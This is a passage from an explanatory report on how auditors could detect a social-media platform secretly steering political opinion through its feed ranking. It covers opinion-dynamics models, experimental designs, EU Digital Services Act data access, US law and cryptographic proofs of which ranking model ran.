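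Chronological feeds also differ between studies. On X, the feed showed recent posts from accounts the user followed, while Brady and colleagues drew theirs from posts across Bluesky. A result measured against one baseline might not hold against the other.

As in an exposure audit, an auditor with access to the ranking system could instead compare the feed with one ranked the same way but without a suspected demotion rule. Any difference in opinion then comes from the rule. Adding a group with a chronological feed would show the effect of the ranking as a whole, but would split the sample three ways.

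A slant inside the trained model would remain in both feeds. To isolate it, the auditor would need a second model, trained on data from before the suspected steering, and probably only the platform could build one.

### When the platform changes the feed during the test

The Meta experiments had this problem. Courthouse News reports that Meta made 63 emergency "break glass" changes to Facebook's feed around the 2020 election to push down untrustworthy sources, and that researchers estimated these changes cut views of misinformation by at least 24 percent. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues, in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), showed that the changes reduced misinformation in the control group of the chronological-feed experiment, which was meant to represent Facebook's ordinary algorithm. Readers could therefore wrongly conclude that the ordinary algorithm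 shows less misinformation than a chronological feed.

Nothing suggests that Meta did this to influence the study. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the company could reject a proposed design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds and could not censor findings. But those terms did not stop it from changing the feed during the experiment.

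A platform that wanted to hide its steering could do the same on purpose. In the four-user network, if the platform stops hiding posts three steps before the final survey, only 0.011 of the original 0.095 shift remains. If it knew who was in the experiment, it could also exempt those people and keep the policy running for everyone else. A platform that runs the test itself knows who the participants are, and it also chooses the comparison feed, the survey questions and the dates.

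Independent experiments are less exposed to this. Gauthier and colleagues used a setting that X already offered to every user, so they did not have to give X a list of participants. They still could not rule out that X had changed its algorithm during the seven weeks, and they saved participants' feeds only at the beginning and the end. Continuous recording is better because it would show a sudden change in ranking. The extension used by Stray and colleagues collected all 196 million items that participants saw in their algorithmic feeds over six months. To detect an exemption, auditors also need feeds from people or sock puppets the platform doesn't associate with the study, so that they can compare them with the control group's feeds.

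## Inferring interference from the opinions themselves

An auditor can also look for steering without recording feeds or running an experiment. Given the follow network and people's current opinions, the auditor asks whether an unaltered feed could have produced those opinions. In the Friedkin-Johnsen (FJ) model, this means running the equilibrium formula in reverse.

### The backward calculation

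Solving the equilibrium equation for the innate opinions instead of the expressed ones gives

s = (I − Λ)^(-1)(I − ΛW)z.

For a single reader, this is

s_i = (z_i − λ_i Σ_j w_ij z_j) / (1 − λ_i).

A reader's opinion mixes their innate opinion with the average opinion in their feed, so an auditor can recover the innate opinion by removing the feed's share. This works for everyone whose innate opinion has some weight (λ_i < 1). To calculate the feed's share, the auditor uses the weights that people's feeds would have without interference. If the real feeds match those weights, the results are people's true innate opinions. Otherwise, some of the results are wrong, and the errors show whose feeds differ.

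In the four-user network, hiding A from B and C from D moves the opinions to 0.2273, 0.4545, 0.6970 and 1. An auditor who assumes that B still reads A and C equally calculates the average of B's feed as 0.4621. The auditor then infers that B's innate opinion is (0.4545 − 0.5 × 0.4621) / 0.5 = 0.447, when it is actually 0.333.

| Innate opinions | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
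| True | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Implied when the platform hides A from B, C from D | 0.000 | 0.447 | 0.667 | 1.303 | 0.604 |
| Implied when the platform hides D from C, B from A | −0.303 | 0.333 | 0.553 | 1.000 | 0.396 |

Under each policy, the mismatch appears for exactly the two readers whose feeds the platform altered, and one of the two values lies outside the 0-to-1 scale. The sign of the mismatch gives the direction of the steering, so the calculation distinguishes two policies that most neutrality checks can't.

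Under the first policy, spillover has also moved the opinions of A and C, but their implied innate opinions are still correct because the calculation uses the current opinions of the authors they read. For any reader, the mismatch is λ_i / (1 − λ_i) times the difference between the averages of the real feed and the assumed one. Multiplying each mismatch by c_i(1 − λ_i) and summing over readers gives the effect on the average opinion, which here is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.114 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.303 = 0.095. This is the full shift, whereas the sensitivity formula gave 0.065.

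To see a mismatch, the auditor needs the true innate opinions. FJ theory traditionally takes these to be people's initial opinions, according to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, so a survey from before the suspected steering could supply them. Without one, the auditor can only look for impossible values, such as D's 1.303. B's 0.447 is not suspicious in itself. If the platform hides only a tenth of the same posts, the implied opinions of B and D are 0.343 and 1.019, and small errors in measuring opinions could easily produce either.

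### A test for dishonest users

Jalan and Papachristou (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics with Multiple Adversaries*, use the backward calculation to detect manipulation by users. In their version of the FJ model, some users act as if they had a different innate opinion from their real one, to draw their neighbors toward the real one. Each picks the false opinion that best keeps their expressed opinion close to both their neighbors' opinions and their own real one. Several such users can be active at once, with conflicting goals.

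The platform observes everyone's expressed opinions, for instance by analyzing the sentiment of posts, and works backwards to calculate their innate opinions. It then runs a one-sample t-test to check whether the average innate opinion differs from a historical average by more than chance would explain. Jalan and Papachristou simulated manipulation by randomly chosen users on the Twitter and Reddit data that Chitra and Musco had used. In five runs at the 5 percent significance level, the test never missed manipulation or reported it when there was none. The t-test doesn't suit their third dataset, a version of Polblogs with 1,490 blogs, because every innate opinion in it is either −1 or 1. They recommend a chi-squared test for such data.

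We can learn little from these error rates about how the test would perform in practice. The simulated platform knew the exact network, everyone's susceptibility and the true average innate opinion, whereas a real platform would have only estimates of all three. With exact values and no manipulation, the backward calculation returns the true innate opinions, and their average equals the historical one, so a false alarm is impossible.

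The test also uses the network less than it appears to. Ties in this version of the model are equally strong in both directions, and everyone in the simulated test has the same susceptibility, so the average implied innate opinion equals the average expressed opinion, as in Chitra and Musco's symmetric networks. The test therefore compares the average opinion on the platform with its historical level, and the network affects only the estimated margin of error. It could mistake the effect of a scandal that changed many minds for interference, and it might miss two groups of liars pulling equally hard in opposite directions.

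A second algorithm is designed to identify the manipulators. It assumes that innate opinions can be predicted from what the platform knows about users, such as their community or position in the network. The platform fits this prediction with robust regression, which repeatedly sets aside the users who fit worst so that they don't distort the result. It then flags the users whose implied innate opinions are furthest from the prediction. The platform must choose in advance how many users to flag.

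Jalan and Papachristou prove that this method finds every manipulator in a network of two communities if community membership determines innate opinions and there are fewer manipulators than a seventeenth of the larger community's size. With 800 people in the larger community, the guarantee covers up to 47 manipulators. They describe the method's accuracy as high on all three datasets in experiments where 5 to 20 percent of users misreport. Polblogs is an easy case, though, because a blog's community label gives its innate opinion exactly.

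### When the platform is the suspect

In Jalan and Papachristou's setup, the platform knows the influence weights and investigates its users. If the platform is the suspect, the auditor has to doubt those weights. Even if the platform honestly supplies the weights actually in force, the backward calculation gives innate opinions of 0, 0.333, 0.667 and 1, and nothing looks wrong. The calculation exposes hiding only if the auditor uses the weights of a feed without any hiding.

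A follow network is a poor substitute for those weights, because it shows whom people follow but not how they divide their attention. If B prefers C and gives C 74 percent of the feed, B ends up with the same opinion as when the platform hides A, and the implied innate opinion is again 0.447. There may be no fixed set of normal weights. In *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (2024), which doesn't use the FJ model, the recommender normally influences the weights at every step.

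A large mismatch now flags a reader whose feed was unusual, so the flagged readers are the targets of the steering. There may be many targets, but robust regression relies on most people being unaffected. If a policy shifts most readers a little, the regression will treat the shifted opinions as normal.

An auditor who suspects steering in one direction can reasonably test the plain average, but a platform can evade this test. When the platform hides all of A's posts from B and half of B's posts from A, the two mismatches cancel and the average implied innate opinion stays at 0.500. The average expressed opinion still rises, and weighting each mismatch by c_i(1 − λ_i) reveals the rise. To detect the rise this way, the auditor needs a network that allows one-way influence, rather than the two-way ties of Jalan and Papachristou.

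Everything described so far also requires knowing people's susceptibilities. *On Online Control of Opinion Dynamics* (2026) points out that surveys can't measure these reliably, because people rarely judge their own susceptibility accurately. The paper instead estimates susceptibility while steering people toward a target, which a platform can do but an outside auditor can't.

### Learning the influence weights

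An auditor who doesn't know the weights can try to estimate them. In small groups, researchers can ask people who influenced them. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (Ravazzi, Dabbene and colleagues, 2020) describes how Friedkin and Johnsen had 30 groups of four people discuss a series of risky choices. The participants recorded their opinions before and after each discussion, then divided a set of chips among themselves and the others to show who had influenced them. Researchers can't do this with thousands of strangers, so they infer the weights from the opinions.

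From a single topic, an auditor who knows B's innate opinion and susceptibility can infer only the average opinion in B's feed, which is 0.576 under the first policy. Hiding A and returning the attention to B gives that average, but so does a feed with 26 percent A and 74 percent C. A second topic can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose A starts at 1 on the new topic and everybody else starts at 0. B stays at 0 if the platform hides A, but rises to 0.077 if A still gets 26 percent of B's attention.

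Each topic adds one equation for each reader. The survey by Ravazzi and colleagues states that if the auditor knows the susceptibilities, and opinions differ enough between topics, then as many topics as there are users will determine every weight. Fewer are enough when people read only a few others. For that case, the survey reports a result by Ravazzi, Tempo and Dabbene, who look for the network with the fewest links that fits the data. If everyone has the same susceptibility λ, the number of topics that guarantees success with high probability is proportional to

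((1 + λ) / (1 − λ))² × d × log n,

where n is the number of users and d is the largest number of people anyone reads. The first factor is 9 when λ is 0.5 and 361 when λ is 0.9, so highly susceptible people require about forty times as many topics. Their final opinions retain little trace of where they started. The survey adds that networks in which a few people have most of the links are harder to recover than networks with evenly spread links, and online networks tend to be of the harder kind.

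The guarantee assumes that initial opinions vary independently between topics and between people, but political opinions don't. Someone's view on taxes helps predict their view on immigration, so twenty political questions may provide only as much information as a few independent ones.

A known follow list makes the task easier. According to the survey, each reader's weights can be estimated separately, so an auditor could study a sample of readers and ignore everyone else's weights. A reader who follows 200 accounts has at most 200 unknown weights, however large the platform is. Still, few people would answer questions on 200 topics, and the auditor would also need the opinions of all 200 authors on each topic.

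Using several topics also assumes that the weights are the same for all of them. A platform that wants to move opinion on immigration might hide posts about immigration and leave the rest alone. The auditor could exploit this by estimating the normal weights from sport or gardening and checking whether they explain opinions on immigration. The survey describes a suitable model, in which the influence networks for different topics differ in only a few links. But the weights may also differ without interference, because people may trust different friends on football and on politics.

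An auditor could instead observe one topic for a long time. *Randomized opinion dynamics over networks* (Ravazzi, Hojjatinia and colleagues, 2018) uses a version of the FJ model in which people meet at random, so their opinions keep fluctuating. If B's opinion tends to rise shortly after A's does, A probably influences B. The method estimates the weights from such correlations and works even when some observations are missing. In simulations with 50 users, each with three links, it needed about 50,000 samples to identify the links, even with every opinion observed at every step. At one sample a day, that would take about 137 years. An audit might need fewer samples, because the simulated users were very susceptible (between 0.9 and 1), which makes the problem harder, and an auditor with a follow list wouldn't have to discover the links. Even so, surveys could never supply this much data,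 and only automatic scoring of posts might.

*Active Sensing of Social Networks* (Wai, Scaglione and Leshem, 2016) reduces the burden by using accounts whose opinions never change as probes. It adds these stubborn accounts to DeGroot's model. The researcher must know who the stubborn accounts are and who listens to them, and must observe where everyone's opinions settle in several discussions. If enough stubborn accounts independently influence the others, the researcher can recover the relative weights among ordinary users. On a real platform, parties and campaign groups could serve as probes, since their positions are public and rarely change in response to their followers. If a party takes a distinctive position on a new issue and its followers on one side of the scale don't react, they may not have seen the posts.

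### Other explanations for the same opinions

An auditor with a single snapshot of opinions may be unable to tell an altered feed from altered innate opinions. Suppose the platform hides C from D but leaves B's feed alone, while an advertising campaign elsewhere raises B's innate opinion from 0.333 to 0.447. All four users then end up with exactly the opinions they have under the first policy, so the auditor can't tell whether the platform altered B's feed. A campaign can't explain D's opinion in the same way, because no innate opinion on the scale could produce it with C still in D's feed. *Optimal Policy Design for Repeated Decision-Making under Social Influence* (Ravazzi, Breschi and colleagues, 2025) gives an FJ model of such campaigns, in which a policymaker uses incentives and information to shift each person's innate term and leaves the influence weights alone.

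An earlier survey helps if innate opinions haven't changed since. Repeating the calculation every month is safer, because it shows the auditor whose implied innate opinions moved and when. News can move them too, but it should also reach people whose opinions hiding can't push in the same direction. For example, A reads only B, whose opinion is higher, so hiding posts can't raise A's opinion directly. If A's implied innate opinion rises along with B's, hiding probably isn't the cause.

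Susceptibility creates another ambiguity. Someone with a susceptibility of 0.5 who reads only other people settles at the same opinion as someone with a susceptibility of 0.75 who gives two thirds of their attention to their own current view. Wai and colleagues and the 2020 survey attribute this to the lack of information in final opinions about how often people interact. Observing opinions on more topics doesn't resolve it. An auditor therefore can't detect some hiding from settled opinions without knowing the reader's susceptibility. If the platform hides half of everything from a reader with a susceptibility of 0.5, and the freed attention returns to the reader's own opinion, the reader settles at the same opinion as someone with a susceptibility of one third would on a full feed.

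A wrong assumption about susceptibility can also make a neutral platform appear to be steering opinions. Suppose the platform hides nothing in the four-user network, but the auditor assumes a susceptibility of 0.6 when it is really 0.5. The implied innate opinions are then −0.093, 0.315, 0.685 and 1.093, and the first and last are impossible. Their average is still 0.500, whereas the first steering policy raises it to 0.604, so the average is a better sign of steering here than the impossible values. This depends on the network being symmetrical, because the errors may not cancel when there are more people on one side than the other.

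Surveying too early can mislead the auditor in the same way. If the auditor surveys the four users after a single step of averaging, before opinions have settled, B's implied innate opinion is 0.25 and C's is 0.75, again without any hiding. Two surveys one step apart would fix this, since the auditor could subtract the influence of the earlier opinions from the later ones. But a step has no specified length in the model.

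Measurement errors grow in the backward calculation because it divides by 1 − λ_i. If every measured opinion has a standard error of 0.05, the standard error of B's implied innate opinion is about 0.11, as large as the mismatch from hiding all of A's posts. If B's susceptibility were 0.9, it would be about 0.6. Averaging over many readers reduces the noise. With a susceptibility of 0.5 and a prior survey of the same accuracy, roughly 1,100 readers like B would give an 80 percent chance of detecting an average mismatch of 0.01. This assumes independent errors, but an error in one popular author's score affects everyone who reads that author.

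Yes-or-no data may contain no evidence of steering. The first policy moves nobody across 0.5, so an auditor who records only which side each person is on sees no change. The auditor can at least avoid overconfidence with such data by using the method of Xing and colleagues, which checks whether any combination of innate opinions and susceptibilities from a chosen range could have produced the observed answers on a given network. If none could, the auditor can reject the whole range, allowing for a small margin of error. Otherwise, an unaltered feed is possible but not confirmed.

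Even a rejection may mean only that people don't follow the FJ model. Take a reader with an innate opinion of 0.2 and a susceptibility of 0.5 who follows two authors, at 0.3 and 0.9. The model predicts an opinion of 0.4. If the reader ignores the distant author, as people do under bounded confidence, the opinion is 0.25 and the backward calculation gives an impossible innate opinion of −0.1. The result is the same if the platform hides the distant author and the other one gets all the attention. An auditor can't determine from these opinions whether the reader scrolled past the posts or never received them, but could do so from a record of what the feed showed.

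## What auditors can obtain and verify

The pair-level test needs a log of which authors' posts reached which readers, and an experiment needs random assignment and an opinion survey. Both need a baseline feed. An auditor who doesn't trust the platform will also want proof that the ranker being examined produced the feeds. Anyone with money can run a survey, but the platform holds most of the other evidence, and access to it depends largely on which country's users the audit concerns.

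| Evidence | Available in late 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Log of reader-author pairs | Vetted researchers can apply for it in the EU | Posts the ranker considered but didn't show, unless the platform keeps them |
| Baseline feed | The largest platforms must offer EU users a feed without profiling | The platform's own ranking before demotions |
| Random assignment | Researchers can pay users to switch feeds | Assignment of whole groups of connected people |
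| Opinion survey | Any polling firm can run one | A link between answers and logs, which normally needs consent |
| Proof of which ranker ran | EU regulators can inspect systems and demand explanations | Anything an outsider can check |

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to very large platforms, those that 10 percent of the EU population visit each month. The European Commission designates these platforms and enforces the rules against them. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission designated Reddit and Roblox in August 2026.

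Article 27 of the Act requires platforms to state the main criteria behind their recommendations and why some count more than others. An auditor learns only the rules from this, and a description such as "posts we predict will interest you" fits both of the opposite policies on the four-user network.

Article 38 is more useful because it requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling, which gives auditors a baseline and a way to run experiments. Gauthier and colleagues could randomly assign X users to feeds without X's help because X already had a chronological setting. In the EU, researchers can try the same design on any very large platform, although the alternative feed may rank posts by popularity instead of time.

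Privacy guidance limits how auditors can compare the personalized and non-profiling feeds. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advise platforms to present the options equally and to stop collecting data for profiling while a user has the non-profiling feed switched on. A participant who returns to the personalized feed after seven weeks would then get recommendations based on an old profile. An auditor can avoid this by comparing two similar groups, one on each feed, instead of switching the same people back and forth.

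Each year, very large platforms must also assess the systemic risks of their services, including harm to elections and civic discourse, and consider how their recommenders contribute. This assessment comes closest to addressing neutral effect, the most demanding meaning of neutrality. But the platform assesses itself, and the Act doesn't require it to estimate what opinions would have been under another feed.

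Independent firms then audit the platform's compliance, also yearly. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, write that these firms have mostly checked procedures, and that X switched auditors after receiving the first cycle's only critical report. Such an audit can confirm that a platform has a process for election risks without examining any feeds.

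The Act also restricts shadow banning. When a platform demotes a post for breaking the law or the platform's own rules, it must normally tell the author and give a reason. It also sends a copy of the reason, without personal data, to a public database. An auditor can use the database to count demotions by platform, date and stated ground, but not by the author's politics, so even a simple check of whether left-wing and right-wing authors are demoted at equal rates isn't possible. The database contains no information about readers. It also excludes ordinary ranking decisions, so it would not record steering inside a trained model.

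### Data for researchers

Article 40 gives researchers one way to get publicly accessible data and another to get internal data, for which regulators must first vet the researcher. *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* explains that researchers anywhere in the world can qualify if they study risks in the EU.

Public data became harder to get before the Act took full effect. Twitter ended free research access in 2023, and Meta closed its CrowdTangle tool a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Platforms now provide research interfaces, but these leave out much of what users see. Bekavac and Palmieri used sock puppets to record posts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, then requested the same posts through the official interfaces. Instagram's minimum follower counts alone excluded 49 percent of the posts. TikTok's interface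 supplied 32 of the 186 data fields its website sends to a browser, and the fields the platforms removed included flags for demotion. Within weeks, 18 to 23 percent of the TikTok posts became unavailable, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts.

Missing posts are a serious problem for an audit of hiding, because a platform is more likely to have demoted or removed the missing posts than the others. Even complete public data would show only each author's total reach, not whether the followers reached were above or below the author on the opinion scale.

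Vetted access could give auditors data on individual pairs of users. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2025), which sets out the procedure, lists examples of data that researchers can request, including records of the content each user was exposed to, networks of relationships, the data behind personalized recommendations, the results of A/B tests (experiments in which a platform shows different versions to different users) and records of changes to moderation systems. An auditor could ask for a random sample of readers, the accounts they follow, the posts they saw and where those posts appeared in the feed, but would still have to estimate everyone's opinions.

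The list doesn't mention posts that the ranker considered but didn't show. "Data related to content recommendations" seems broad enough to cover them, but a platform can ask the regulator to amend a request for data it doesn't have, for example because it deletes its candidate lists every night.

The procedure opened in late October 2025 and has been slow. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A day later, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that no researcher had obtained access. One team applied for TikTok data on the first day, and Ireland's regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026. It failed five of seven criteria, according to the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed*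 (2026). The team hadn't proved its status as vetted researchers or given enough evidence that it was independent of commercial interests and could keep the data secure. Better paperwork might fix these problems, but the refusal took 80 working days, which is too long for an auditor interested in an election three months away.

After a request is approved, a platform can still seek amendments and mediation, and a legal briefing on Mondaq says it may be able to challenge the request under Irish law. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) finds that platforms also interpret "data" narrowly, as aggregated and predefined sets. An aggregate could be enough for the signed test if it separated upward from downward pulls, but probably no platform has such a total ready.

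### Enforcement so far

The Commission's strongest action on data access has concerned public data. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures in researcher access. The decision established that platforms can't use their contracts to ban researchers from scraping (collecting public pages automatically), according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*.

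On 15 July 2026, the Commission announced that it had accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act, according to Reuters' *EU accepts action plan by Elon Musk's X to become more transparent*. X promised free access to data, faster screening of applicants and terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape. It has six months to comply and will then undergo an external audit. In *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission acknowledges that the board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, largely because of its audit measures. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X has not promised to refrain from blocking scrapers by technical means. They want the auditor to compare the data that researchers receive with what users see. Neither X's commitments nor this comparison would cover internal exposure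 logs.

Cases about recommenders have mostly concerned harms other than opinion steering. In February 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over addictive design (AiSeek, *EU Commission preliminarily finds TikTok in breach of DSA over feed risks*, 2026). In July, it accused Meta of failing to limit the risks of features such as infinite scrolling and personalized recommendations (MediaPost, *EU Commission*, 2026). In November, it issued another preliminary finding against TikTok, for leading users into "rabbit holes" of similar videos. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* lists sadness, isolation and body image as examples of the harmful content. TikTok disputes the finding and could face a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

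Two investigations come closer to political steering. In December 2024, the Commission opened proceedings on whether TikTok had managed the risks of its recommender during Romania's presidential election. In January 2026, it extended an investigation of X to cover the risks of its recommenders, including the switch to a Grok-based system. It also opened a separate investigation into Grok's image tools. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, wrote on 3 December that the Grok case will show whether regulators can enforce the Act at all. Political steering would be much harder to prove than the obvious harm in that case, which concerns sexualized images of children.

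In October 2026, the High Court ruled that TikTok, X and Meta must give Ofcom, Britain's regulator, large amounts of data about how they moderate harmful content. *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom* (Hudson, 2026) calls the case the first legal test of Ofcom's new power to request data. The ruling strengthens Ofcom but does not itself give independent auditors any data.

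### What American law counts as bias

US states have focused on how platforms treat speakers. A 2021 Texas law, HB 20, forbids the largest platforms from censoring people because of their viewpoint, and its definition of censorship includes denying a post "equal access or visibility". Read literally, it would cover a policy that hides A's posts from B because A is further left, even if the platform does the same to an author on the right. To challenge the policy, A would first have to discover that B never saw the posts.

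Florida's law of the same year, SB 7072, forbids platforms from shadow banning posts by or about political candidates and requires them to apply their standards consistently. A steering policy could leave candidates alone and hide only ordinary users' posts. It could also look consistent by applying one rule to everyone, such as demoting any author whose opinion score is below the reader's.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside the appeals court rulings on the Florida and Texas laws and sent the cases back for fuller analysis. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a feed a platform compiles by its own standards is expression, and that Texas could not override those choices to achieve a better balance of views. The majority did not decide how this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior. A platform that deliberately favors one side might therefore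 have a stronger constitutional defense than one whose engagement ranker comes to favor that side unintentionally. In the United States, an audit that proves deliberate steering may inform the public without giving anyone grounds to sue.

A 2024 federal law addresses control of TikTok's ranker. It required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to give up control of the US app and not to cooperate in running its recommendation algorithm afterwards. In January 2026, TikTok announced a US joint venture in which Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX each hold 15 percent and ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent. The venture is to retrain the algorithm on US users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud.

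This approach treats foreign influence over the feed as the problem, whichever way the feed leans. Retraining a ranker on American users doesn't make it neutral, because it can learn any political imbalance in their behavior, and American owners can steer it too. Retraining does make older evidence less relevant. Ibrahim and colleagues found a Republican skew on TikTok in 2024, but their experiments can't show whether the retrained model has one.

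### What published code proves

Published code can prove that a rule exists. Twitter's first code release, in 2023, contained labels that recorded whether an author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk. The company said it used them only for measurement, and soon deleted them from the public version. Outsiders could not check whether it had also deleted them from the system it was running.

Proving that a rule doesn't exist is harder. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2025 code doesn't use its political labels for ranking, but X may run other settings. X later published its engagement weights, which reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it, because the ranking also depends on a trained model. Two copies of the same code with different learned numbers could carry out the two opposite policies on the four-user network. An auditor therefore needs the trained model and enough real data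 on readers and posts to run it. The auditor would also need the model's training data to find out whether past hiding taught it a bias.

The company may also run a different version from the one it published, or several versions at once for different users. Even with the monthly releases Musk has promised, the model could change between releases.

An auditor with access to the logs could test whether recorded timelines came from the published ranker by giving it the same candidate posts and checking whether it puts them in the recorded order. If 1,000 randomly chosen timelines all match, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.3 percent of timelines came from something else. If the platform altered only one timeline in 1,000, a sample of this size would contain no altered timelines 37 percent of the time. Even so few alterations could matter, because in the Friedkin-Johnsen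 (FJ) model a few readers can have much more influence than the rest. The auditor should therefore sample those readers more heavily.

### Proving which model ran

Cryptography lets auditors check the ranker without seeing it. The platform first publishes a commitment to its model, a short string of characters computed from the model's learned numbers. The string reveals nothing about those numbers, but the platform can't swap in a different model later without being caught. When the model scores a post, the platform can produce a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model gives this score for this input, and anyone can check the proof. The proof keeps the model secret. It also keeps the reader's data secret if the platform publishes a commitment to the data instead of the data itself.

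Producing these proofs takes a lot of computation. *ZKML* (Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated them for Twitter's published ranking model. Each proof took minutes to produce and a fraction of a second to check. At five minutes per score, proving the scores of all 1,700 candidates for one timeline would take almost six days on one machine. Larger models need other techniques. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) produced a proof for a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes.

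A platform could commit to every score as it computes it, and an auditor could later demand proofs for only a random sample. A thousand five-minute proofs would take about 83 hours of machine time, which a large company could easily afford.

A valid proof shows only that the committed model processed the stated input correctly, and the platform still chooses that input. If the platform removes A's posts from B's candidate list before scoring, B never sees them, yet every remaining score can be proved correct. The commitment therefore has to cover the candidate list and any filters applied after scoring.

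Even a complete proof that a platform used the ranker it committed to does not show whether that ranker steers opinions. A platform could commit to a ranker that demotes every author whose opinion is below the reader's, then prove that it applied this ranker faithfully to each feed. The average opinion in the FJ model would still rise. The proof is still useful if the committed ranker has passed an auditor's test for steering, because it shows that users got that ranker.

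The same tools could prove the result of a steering test. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol in which a company commits to its model and training data, proves that training on the data produced the model, and then answers an auditor's questions with further proofs. The paper's training proofs covered simple recommenders and image classifiers. In principle, a platform could use such a protocol to compute the hidden shares of upward and downward pulls and publish only the two totals. The auditor would no longer have to trust the platform's arithmetic, but would still need evidence that the logs were genuine and the opinion scores unbiased.

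### Keeping the audit honest

A platform that detects an audit may behave differently during it. Vetted access gives the platform ample warning, because it receives each request and the regulator publishes a summary. Requests for past data are safer than requests for future data, provided the platform has kept the past data and can't alter it.

This makes retained logs the most important safeguard. The Commission took a limited step in this direction in January 2025, when it ordered X to preserve internal documents about changes to its recommender until the end of the year. Such documents can reveal a plan to steer, but auditors need feeds to run the pair-level test. Suppose a platform produces a billion timelines a day and keeps the full candidate list for one in 10,000, chosen at random. With 1,700 candidates per timeline and 100 bytes for each, it would store 17 gigabytes a day, which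 is trivial for a large company. If it also publishes a daily commitment to these records, it can't change them after an auditor asks to see them.

The auditor should choose the dates and readers for the sample only after the platform has published the commitments. An auditor can also take unannounced samples from outside the platform by creating new sock puppets at irregular intervals, from different places and devices, and checking whether their feeds agree with the official records.

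Auditors can also check those records against data from real users. Under European data protection law, people can request the data a company holds about them and pass it on to researchers. TikTok's download, for example, includes a list of videos the user has watched. Donated data rarely shows what the ranker rejected, and the donors are volunteers, but the platform doesn't know in advance who they will be. If donors' files contain posts that are missing from the platform's logs for the same people, the logs are incomplete.

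Insiders can supply information that no log contains, such as the reason for a ranking change. In April 2024, the Commission opened an anonymous channel for reporting DSA breaches. Such a channel is of little use if employees fear being fired or sued for breach of confidentiality, so they need protection from retaliation as much as anonymity. Insiders can also tell auditors which groups of readers to examine, which can save them from searching millions of pairs.

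### The platforms' objections

Privacy is the platforms' strongest objection, since a pair-level log with opinion scores is highly sensitive. Platforms can also cite the Cambridge Analytica case. In 2018, Facebook estimated that the political consultancy might have received data on up to 87 million people through an academic's app.

Bekavac and Palmieri reply that X sold comparable access to public data to anyone for $5,000 a month, so the data can hardly be too sensitive for vetted researchers. That is a good answer for public posts, but X didn't sell people's reading histories. The delegated regulation lets regulators require researchers to analyze these histories in a secure environment, without taking them away. The signed test suits this arrangement because researchers need to export only a few totals. Someone still has to estimate readers' politics inside the environment, which some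 users will reasonably dislike.

Platforms also argue that their ranking methods are trade secrets and that spammers could exploit them. Under the delegated regulation, commercial considerations are not grounds for automatically refusing access, though they can justify stricter conditions. An exposure audit doesn't need the ranker's code or learned parameters, and spammers would learn little from two totals published months later. Both concerns are stronger for publishing the trained model. Zero-knowledge proofs can help with that, although existing methods usually reveal the model's architecture.

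The third objection is editorial freedom. If a newspaper may favor a party, a platform can claim the same right, and *Moody v. NetChoice* supports that claim in the United States. But a newspaper's readers can all see the same front page and judge its slant, whereas nobody can see all of a platform's feeds. The philosopher Étienne Brown argues in *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation*, on the Blog of the APA, that hidden moderation wrongs citizens by preventing them from finding out whether political speakers get a fair chance to influence others. A platform could accept this argument for disclosure and still keep its right to choose what to promote.

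Brown suggests letting all users see the history of moderation applied to any post or account, except where disclosure would help someone break the law. This would expose many secret penalties. But it would distinguish the two opposite policies on the four-user network only if it also recorded which readers the platform hid the post from, and publishing that would violate those readers' privacy. Brown also suggests releasing the results of platforms' internal research, which avoids the privacy problem but depends on the platform asking the right question.

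A government that can both inspect political feeds and order changes to them could steer opinion itself, or punish a platform for carrying its critics. Separating the two powers would reduce this danger. Independent researchers could measure the feed and publish their methods and totals, while courts decided whether the platform had broken any law.
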